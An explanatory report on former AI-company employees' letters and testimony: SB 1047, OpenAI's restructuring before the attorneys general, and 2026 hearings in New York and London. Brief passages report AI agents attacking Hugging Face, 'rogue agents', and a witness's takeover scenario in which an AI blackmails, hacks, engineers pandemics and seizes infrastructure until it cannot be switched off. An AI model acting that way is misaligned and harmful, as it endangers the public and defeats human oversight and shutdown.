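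It is not clear that Anthropic endorsed the resulting bill. Brice reports that the company's letter to Newsom neither supported nor opposed it, and Tech.co quotes the letter as calling some parts still "concerning or ambiguous". However, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) describes Anthropic as a cautious supporter. Saunders had not yet joined Anthropic when he signed his letter.

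### OpenAI's reply

Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047". OpenAI gave TechCrunch a similar statement, pointed to the bills in Congress it had endorsed, and repeated that rules should be federal for reasons of national security and competitiveness. A copy of the TechCrunch story circulates as *Disappointed but not surprised*.

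As reported, the reply did not specify what the letter had got wrong or address any of the five charges. But OpenAI had some grounds for complaint. Saunders and Kokotajlo accused the company of "scare tactics" but, unlike Wiener, did not try to answer its argument that federal agencies are better equipped to deal with weapons risks. That argument took up a large part of Kwon's letter.

### The September statement

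The statement of 9 September came from a much larger group and went only to Newsom, since his was the only decision left. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported around 120 signers, while Tech.co counted 113. On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) claimed more than 120 in their release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). People may have kept adding their names. The sponsors describe them all as "employees at frontier AI companies", although many had already left.

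According to a San Francisco Standard breakdown quoted by Tech.co, 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. If the total was 113, the other 76 were former employees of various companies or worked for developers that had not opposed the bill. Neither Tech.co nor Axios gives separate figures for those two groups. Tech.co says some signers were anonymous but does not say how many.

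Tech.co's headline about workers who "rebel against employers" therefore fits about a third of the signers. It does not fit Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had helped shape the bill. Nor does it fit Rob Keele, whom Axios lists. He was head of legal at xAI, and its owner, Elon Musk, had publicly said California should probably pass the bill. Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, but none of them still worked for a company that opposed the bill.

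Fifteen current OpenAI employees signed the statement, up from only four who had signed the Right to Warn letter three months earlier, in June. OpenAI's release of former staff from their non-disparagement agreements may have made people less afraid to speak. It probably also helped that the new statement made no accusations. Even so, the 37 current employees who signed were a small part of the staff of these companies. Their signatures show that some employees disagreed with their companies, but not how many, since those who didn't sign could have opposed the bill, feared for their jobs or never heard of the statement.

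The September statement is short and general. It warns that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons, and calls SB 1047 a meaningful step forward. It explains little about why the signers believed this, and unlike the August letter, which listed incidents at a named company and argued against its lobbying, it describes no incidents and reports no test results.

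One sentence did draw on what the signers knew from their work. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. People who build and test these models are well placed to judge whether such measures are feasible. Some opponents had denied that companies could do what the bill asked. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible" and said they would reduce access to the most advanced work in the field.

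However, besides testing before release, the bill required developers to describe how their tests dealt with the possibility that someone would later modify the model to cause critical harm. This is much harder for a company that lets anyone download its models, and the statement is worded too generally to show whether the signers thought it was feasible too.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors must face severe consequences. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, replying "I disagree" to those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He sided with Saunders and Kokotajlo on whether to wait for the federal government, writing that a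 California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

He objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He feared that the law would give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's text supports his point about coverage. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million cost floor would have risen only with inflation. A dangerous model that cost less would have been exempt unless it was a costly modification of a larger one. Supporters could reply that this was a reason to add smaller models later, and that the floor spared start-ups the expense of compliance.

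Newsom's second complaint was that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The business coalition had similarly objected that the bill was "regulating the technology itself". Many laws regulate uses, which suits harms such as a biased hiring tool but is less suited to the dangers that worried the insiders. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use the same general-purpose model that other people use to write emails, so the developer cannot tell from the intended setting whether the model is safe.

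The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. By his account, the bill's duties were lighter than "stringent standards" might suggest.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and the letters were vulnerable on this point. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, whereas the costs of compliance were real. Saunders and Kokotajlo had conceded that nothing catastrophic had happened yet. They argued that a state should have rules in place before dangerous systems exist, and a record of past disasters could not settle that. Measurements of what models can do might have helped,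 but neither letter offered any. Saunders came closer to providing such evidence in the Senate on 17 September, when he discussed OpenAI's o1.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that leading AI experts had crafted the bill and that any suggestion it lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd". The experts' involvement does not show what evidence they had. Wiener's stronger objection was that Newsom's office had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still amend the text.

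The veto message does not mention either letter, the five charges against OpenAI or the whistleblower protections. Newsom had no obligation to answer the letters, and the insiders were a small part of a campaign that also included unions, academics, actors and, by the sponsors' count, more than 4,000 callers to his office in September. But he gave no reason for rejecting the whistleblower protections, and none of his objections to the bill's coverage applies to them, because they would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk from any AI model, however small or cheap, as long as their employer also developed a covered model.

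On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower bill that required the state's emergency services office to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He also asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047, to help develop new guardrails. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies (Fortune, 2025).

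## What did former OpenAI staff tell the attorneys general about the restructuring?

On 17 April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees joined law professors, economists, AI researchers and campaigners in writing to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They asked the officials to stop OpenAI from removing its business from its nonprofit's control. The group published the letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), six days later.

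The signers of this letter had to show that OpenAI's plan would break existing charity law, whereas insiders who supported SB 1047 only had to argue that new rules would be wise. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Either official could go to court to block the plan.

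Jennings had already opened a review in October 2024, and The Markup (2025) reported in January that Bonta's office wanted to know how OpenAI intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit.

### What OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015 and raised $130.5 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors.

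OpenAI's for-profit business operated under several limits. The nonprofit's board managed it through a company that the nonprofit wholly owned, and the business's operating agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of making a profit. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the letter, said the cap was 100 times the money invested, in a statement quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. Microsoft, a major investor, had rights to OpenAI's technology but not to AGI.

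In December 2024 OpenAI announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation and take control of its own operations. The nonprofit would receive shares in the new company and hire staff to run charitable projects in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board could consider investors' interests only when doing so served the mission, a limit that would not apply to the new company's directors. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion investment round led by SoftBank.

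### The argument of the April letter

The signers began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which define its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and rule out private gain. They argued that building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, not the purpose itself. They quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project.

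They then turned to *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. Anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose is beyond the charity's legal powers. In the signers' view, giving up control of the business was such a threat, because it put six safeguards at risk:

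1. Profit comes second to the charitable purpose.
2. OpenAI's leaders have a duty to advance that purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it.
3. Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns everything above it.
4. A majority of the board is independent.
5. AGI, once OpenAI builds it, belongs to the nonprofit.
6. OpenAI will stop competing and assist another project in the situation the Charter describes.

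Only the loss of the first two safeguards followed directly from OpenAI's announcement. The signers relied on press reports that the profit caps would be removed, and assumed that the new company would own any AGI unless OpenAI arranged otherwise. OpenAI had not said what would happen to the independent board majority or the promise to assist a rival.

Much of the letter's argument relies on Altman's own testimony. In May 2023, he told the same Senate subcommittee that later heard from Saunders and Toner that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission. He described every safeguard on the list except the last. The signers asked what had changed by September 2024 to make these safeguards obstacles.

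The former employees also warned Bonta and Jennings that their offices would lose power. The attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's board to its duty, but only shareholders could sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, and they would usually have a financial reason not to.

OpenAI had promised that the plan would create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history. The signers replied that the nonprofit's new shares would only replace its existing financial interest, so OpenAI was offering nothing for control. They also thought that no price would be enough, because no sum could now buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a nuclear safety charity that sold control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. As precedent, they cited a Pennsylvania case in which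 the attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in Hershey Foods.

Obsolete offers a possible exception to the claim about price. If OpenAI slowed down for safety, its competitors could overtake it, so a fully independent nonprofit with $150 billion to spend on lobbying for binding safeguards might achieve more. The challenge is reasonable and comes from a sympathetic source, since Lovely's fellowship was at a funder of Encode AI, one of the groups behind the letter. However, OpenAI had not proposed such a nonprofit.

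OpenAI's main argument for restructuring was that it had to compete for investment and talent. The signers answered that competing would serve OpenAI's mission only if humanity were better off with OpenAI reaching AGI before its competitors, which they doubted. They cited reports that the company had cut back safety testing, failed to give its AGI safety team the computing power it had promised, and lobbied privately against regulation it supported in public. If the worry was that a Chinese company might reach AGI first, they argued, OpenAI could lend its resources to another American developer or to the government.

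All of these alleged failures happened while the nonprofit was in control. The signers acknowledged this difficulty in a footnote and said the remedy was to enforce the commitment rather than remove it. That answers the legal point but does not explain why the nonprofit's board had not already enforced the commitment.

The group therefore asked the attorneys general not only to halt the plan but also to preserve all six safeguards and put 13 questions to OpenAI about matters such as investor pressure, directors' conflicts of interest and Microsoft's rights to AGI. The group also wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision removed, a majority of the board to have no personal interest in the business, and the board to have enough expertise, staff and information to stand up to management. The attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, would oversee these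 changes to the board.

### What the former employees knew

Press reports differ on how many former employees signed. Goldman counts nine but leaves out Page Hedley, whose name comes first on the signature list. The Associated Press refers to Hedley and nine others, which matches the letter. SiliconANGLE, in *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025), gives eleven, including four anonymous current employees, but appears to have confused the letter with the earlier Right to Warn letter. The article quotes Right to Warn and names people who signed or endorsed only that letter.

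The ten were Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. They all used their names, and none still worked at OpenAI. In total, 35 people and two organisations signed, including Margaret Mitchell, who had testified to the Senate about Google.

According to Obsolete, the letter's three main authors were Hedley, a lawyer; Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI; and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, so he had left before the company created the structure he was defending. Seven of the other signers stayed at OpenAI until 2024, but the letter does not draw on anything they saw there. Its 91 footnotes cite court cases, company documents, interviews and news articles. Even the charges about safety testing come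 from the *Financial Times* and the *Washington Post*.

The personal statements accompanying the letter add little inside information. Hedley told the Associated Press that he had watched OpenAI cut corners on testing and rush out products in recent years, but he had left long before then. Tondwalkar stressed the promise to stop and assist a rival, which is in the public Charter. Stiennon said OpenAI might one day build technology "that could get us all killed", which is a prediction rather than something he witnessed.

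The signers chose to work at OpenAI, so they can say whether its staff took the nonprofit's promises seriously. But the legal case would have been just as strong without their accounts, because an attorney general can check the articles of incorporation and Altman's testimony directly. Relying on public documents also let the signers avoid any conflict with their confidentiality duties.

### OpenAI's response and the change of plan

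OpenAI said in April that any changes would help the wider public benefit from AI and that its nonprofit would be stronger. It told Goldman that the new company would resemble other public benefit corporations such as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group later pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed worked at Anthropic. OpenAI did not explain in its statement why the nonprofit had to give up control.

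On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and the profit caps would be removed. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes SoftBank's finance chief as saying that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view.

A week later, five people from the group wrote to the attorneys general again. Reuters' *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (2025) reported that they thought the revised plan might be a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. Hedley was the only former OpenAI employee among them.

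In this second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) argued that "control" could mean much less than it had before. The nonprofit managed the existing business directly, while a controlling shareholder normally elects directors and votes on major transactions but does not run the company. The new company's directors would also have to balance the mission against profit, no matter who elected them. If the nonprofit fired them for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same legal duties and might make the same choice. The attorneys general would lose influence too, since their authority reached only as far as the nonprofit's.

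The five asked for a founding document that put directors' duty to the mission and Charter above every other interest. They also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit, including the power to fire directors and executives, or some equally independent way to enforce the duty. They said the profit caps and the ownership of AGI still mattered, but set them aside to concentrate on these requests.

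On 15 May, OpenAI's outside lawyers set out its legal defence in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The letter responded to a 9 April petition from more than 50 California organisations, not to the former employees. That petition, announced in the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, asked Bonta to protect up to $300 billion in charitable assets. Its backers mainly wanted to stop OpenAI from diverting money from charity, while the former employees' group thought that no payment could make up for the loss of control. Still, much of OpenAI's defence applies to both groups.

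The lawyers based their case for restructuring on cost. GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier, and Meta and Google now planned to spend $65 billion and $75 billion respectively in a single year. They said many potential investors had declined recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a new structure. Obsolete finds this hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 round. Both could be true, since some investors can decline a round even when others offer more than the company wants.

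The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would appoint all of the company's directors, could remove them "at any time, for any reason", and would have to consent to major changes. The removal power met one of the requests in the 12 May letter. But the lawyers also confirmed the group's main objection when they explained that directors would have to balance OpenAI's mission, the interests of people affected by the company, and the interests of shareholders. Whitmer told Obsolete that the arrangement was "a far cry" from the nonprofit's existing direct control.

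OpenAI's lawyers also denied that the company had broken charity law. They said the nonprofit's main assets were its stakes in the business, which had always served charitable purposes. They added that charities normally can control businesses, as the Mozilla Foundation controls Firefox's maker. This answers the organisations that had accused OpenAI of diverting assets better than it answers the former employees, who wanted a charity to keep controlling the business. The lawyers said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. That was correct by mid-May, but the petition had described the plan as it stood in April.

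On the 2019 structure, they quoted a brief that twelve former employees had filed in support of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They also said the petition echoed the positions of competitors who would profit from OpenAI's downfall, and accused Musk of harassment and misinformation. The former employees' group replied that none of its signers worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signers supported Musk's lawsuit, but others were wary of it because he owns xAI.

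The lawyers' letter said there was no evidence that employees had backed Altman in November 2023 to protect their own finances. An unnamed former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him told Obsolete that this was "a blatant lie". According to this person, employees were in the middle of a sale of their shares, and some, including the source, had millions of dollars at stake. Many also distrusted Altman but feared that the company would collapse without him. This account reveals more about events inside OpenAI than anything in the April letter, but it came from an anonymous source speaking to a journalist.

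### The terms of October 2025

In late October, Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions. A memorandum dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025) sets out the terms OpenAI accepted in California, and Delaware announced largely the same terms the next day. The table compares these terms with what the group had asked for in April. The financial details come from *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not for Private Gain's assessment of the result.

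| Request in April | Terms in October | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders owe a duty to the mission, and profit comes second | The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security; on other matters they weigh it against shareholders' interests | In part |
| Attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce that duty | Attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit board's duties and the agreed terms | In part |
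| Profit caps stay | No caps; the nonprofit gets about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years | No |
| The promise to stop and assist a rival stays | The company adopts the Charter, but its founding document does not include the promise | Mostly |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No such right | No |
| Directors who undermined the decision lose their seats | No such term | No |
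| Most of the board has no personal interest in the business | Most of the company's directors are independent, as judged by the company's own board | In part |
| The board has enough expertise, staff and information | The nonprofit can use the company's staff, research and models without charge; the head of its safety committee can attend the company's board meetings | In part |
| Attorneys general or an independent body oversee the changes | Regular meetings with California's attorney general, 21 days' notice of major changes, and outside experts at the nonprofit's expense | Mostly |

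The safety terms are the strongest. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or stop its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's head, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. However, the committee already had the power to stop a release, which the attorneys general preserved. Not for Private Gain also noted that the full extent of the committee's powers depends on a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published.

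Outside safety, the nonprofit relies mainly on its power to appoint and remove the company's directors. That power could prove weak, because apart from Kolter the two boards had the same members when the restructuring took effect. California requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, but this cannot remove the conflict between their duties. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also vote to remove up to a third of the company's board in any year. The nonprofit can also give up its controlling shares. It would have to notify Bonta's office before agreeing to a change of control, but the memorandum does not give him an automatic veto.

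The nonprofit ended up with a stake worth about $130 billion, far more than the $30 billion reported in January, but lost its claim to profits above the caps. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a fair exchange without the details of the caps and the right to extra shares. The group also worried that the tenfold target would reward the nonprofit for speed when the public might need caution.

The loss of the nonprofit's claim to AGI also matters to Microsoft, whose rights used to exclude AGI. The group says they no longer do. Fortune (2025) reports that one limit remains, since Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end once AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first.

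The group called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. Others were harsher. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because no one had ever seen it impose its values on the business. Critics quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* thought the company could end up in charge in many ways. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general had made a "hastily arranged deal" and promised to continue the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

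OpenAI must have one more director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board by 28 October 2026. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Any dispute over California's terms goes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Bonta's agreement also depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate information and left out no material facts. An employee's report of a serious omission could therefore have direct legal importance. But the terms do not set up a channel for such reports, and the April letter did not ask for one.

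### How much of this the letter achieved

OpenAI changed its plan 18 days after the April letter reached the attorneys general, but the letter was only one of several pressures. The California organisations had filed their petition a week before the letter. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* refers to even earlier correspondence about OpenAI's status. Musk was suing, and in February he had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The *Financial Times* reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover, so the company had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control.

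The official accounts don't mention the letter either. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and says Jennings had sought since her review began to ensure that the mission came first and the nonprofit had control. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. Both accounts reflect well on the people who gave them, but together they make it unlikely that the letter was the main cause.

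It may have had more influence on the details. In May the group asked for a founding document that put directors' duty to the mission first, and in October the attorneys general secured one that does so on safety and security. They also made the company adopt the Charter, which includes a promise to assist a rival that the group had listed among its six safeguards. Not for Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who called the Charter's adoption "one of the key concessions that we got". But the Charter was already OpenAI's best-known statement of its principles, so Delaware's lawyers could easily have thought of it themselves.

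## What have city councils, other parliaments and closed briefings heard?

Three former employees of frontier AI companies told the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 how dangerous AI development had become and what a city could do about it. Eight days later, a House of Commons committee in London questioned the companies. Members of Congress had already met privately with Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, in September.

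### Who spoke in New York

New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin called the hearing and wanted to pass a package of AI bills. The schedule had 14 panels with dozens of speakers, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Jacob Coxon came in person at Menin's request, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The Associated Press story *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026) calls the witnesses "recently departed". That is true of Coxon and Turner, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years earlier.

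Four companies also testified. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The others sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta. Meta agreed to take part in late September, but the other three agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report. New York's members could question both sides on the same day, whereas in 2024 the Senate heard its four insiders without anyone from a frontier developer on the panel.

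The company representatives testified under oath, but it is still unclear whether the former employees did. Menin had announced that she wanted the companies' answers under oath, so her staff may have thought mainly about the company representatives.

### What the three had seen for themselves

Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images and code before training it for particular tasks. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He resigned about four months later.

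That work qualified him to explain why developers don't fully control their models. He told the Council that developers "grow" an AI system more than they build it and do not understand its drives. The fullest account of the three testimonies, OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, quotes him in English. Margaret Mitchell had made a similar point to the Senate in 2024.

Coxon also said that AI companies work like start-ups, moving fast and fixing things later, which suits "a photo sharing app" but not such a powerful technology. He had worked at two of these companies, but the press accounts of his testimony contain no decision, date or document that outsiders could use to check the charge. His best-known sentence was "I think it is more likely than not that humanity loses control". He had made both the charge and the forecast before. When he resigned, he accused both companies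 of "gambling with our lives", and he then explained his fears on television in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026).

Kokotajlo was more careful to say how he knew what he claimed. He said he had seen the move-fast culture himself at OpenAI and still heard about it from friends at OpenAI and Anthropic. His own observations were old, and the Council could not question the friends who gave him the current accounts.

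He also read out a passage by a current OpenAI researcher, who described colleagues growing dependent on the models "even to perceive the world" and admitted to barely looking at raw code any more. Kokotajlo predicted that within one to three years AI would carry out the whole research process. Humans would then resemble a board of directors that knows its company only through management's reports, with AI systems writing the reports.

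Turner, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, gave the Council its most specific first-hand claim. He said campaigners tried to keep Google out of a Pentagon contract that contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying", but Google signed it without protections it had once promised. He said the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out military and intelligence uses of the technology. A legislature with the right powers could check his account against the Pentagon contract and the purchase agreement. OhmyNews goes further and infers that the Pentagon is probably preparing autonomous weapons or surveillance programmes with Google, but the lack of restrictions in the contract does not show that anyone plans such programmes.

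Turner also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and called himself relatively optimistic for someone in the industry. In his scenario, an AI system would start with blackmail and hacking, then move on to engineering pandemics and controlling critical infrastructure, by which point it would be too late to switch it off. When Menin asked how to weigh safety against the race with China, Turner replied that the United States might be building an adversary at home.

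The agreement among these witnesses is weaker corroboration than it looks. Mint reports that Coxon met Kokotajlo before resigning and that Kokotajlo told him leaving was the right decision. They had therefore already discussed the reckless culture they both later described to the Council, or at least its consequences.

### What the Council got from the companies

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20% because none would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Cahill gave no figure either, saying he did not have Meta's assessment framework to hand, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026).

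The former employees gave numbers, or something close to them, but that does not show that they had measured the risk. Turner called his figure a guess. Dwyer's refusal to guess was defensible, but the harder question for her was how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to train if the company cannot say how likely a disaster is. She said only that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control.

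The companies were no more forthcoming about liability. Menin asked whether they would accept legal responsibility if a model caused serious financial loss, exposed confidential data, or injured or killed someone. Dwyer replied that OpenAI took its responsibility for safety very seriously, but did not say whether it would accept legal responsibility. Friend said that anything illegal without AI remained illegal with it, and asked for a comprehensive federal framework. Graham was open to "smart regulation" and accepted that states and cities had a role in it.

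The exchange that mattered most for future insiders was about a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. She was under oath, so the company's claim about its policies is now on the record, and a later document could contradict it.

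In the press accounts, no company answers the former employees' specific claims, including Turner's about the Pentagon. A Google spokesperson declined to comment to The Business Times, and the other companies did not reply. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reports that an OpenAI executive told the Council, in a letter sent before the hearing, that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and sometimes pauses training to strengthen safeguards.

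One of the ten bills before the Council would require that a person be able to shut down a dangerous system. Coxon thought that such a "kill switch" might help in the short term but would not keep people safe for long. Coxon asked instead for slower development of frontier models, which a city council has little power to bring about.

SpaceXAI did not attend despite its subpoena, though it had written that it wanted to work with the city, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Menin said the Council would go to court to enforce the subpoena. In November the Council passed another of Menin's bills by 44 votes to 5. That bill bans businesses from using customers' personal data to set individual prices, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, a different issue from the one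 the former employees had come to discuss. The Council does not appear to have voted on the AI package by early December.

### Hearings in Washington and London

Kokotajlo addressed a Senate subcommittee the week before he spoke to the Council. Former staff have also testified about matters far from AI safety. Sarah Wynn-Williams, for example, spoke to the Senate in April 2025 about her time at Facebook, now Meta.

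In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its hearing on 13 October 2026. Four former employees turned whistleblowers took part, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The story neither names nor quotes them, and British coverage focused on the executives. Unless the committee's transcript records what they said, no one can assess it.

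Former employees influenced the hearing before it began. In his letter to the companies, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, cited recent warnings from "industry leaders and whistleblowers" as evidence that British policy was not fit for the future. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* quotes the letter and mentions Coxon's resignation that month.

Serving officials then supplied the most useful facts. Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledged that the institute could not block the release of a model it considered dangerous. It tests models before release, but only those that companies choose to hand over. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the arrangement was voluntary for now.

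LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs the company had dropped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't refuse enough" and its alignment had not progressed far enough. He offered this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously, but he was also admitting that a model close to release had failed on safety. In 2024, the public would probably have learned this only from a former employee.

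Duff Gordon and Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith both said their companies would act if British intelligence agencies or the institute warned them about a model. But they added that a developer cannot always turn off a model that other firms run on their own infrastructure, which limits any kill-switch proposal. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports the exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the committee that some safety rules should be mandatory, while Google DeepMind and Meta declined to back that position. Byrne had wanted the hearing to expose such differences.

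### What a closed briefing leaves out

Senator Bernie Sanders held his private briefing at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026. A week earlier, Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that Sanders wanted to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI with members of both parties. According to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), nearly everyone who came was a Democrat, and John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican.

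Because this was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody took minutes or testified under oath, as HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. The public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters. Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more" to set up safeguards. He also said that AI was already designing better AI, and called the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "little Chernobyl". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) takes these quotations from NBC News.

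These remarks establish Hinton's opinion, but not what evidence he showed the members or whether any of them challenged it. He left Google in 2023, so he had no inside knowledge of an attack by another company's agents three years later. Ajeya Cotra, whom Stan listed among the planned speakers, had investigated the attack and was better placed to describe it, but neither SBS nor NDTV Profit confirms that she spoke or reports what she told the members.

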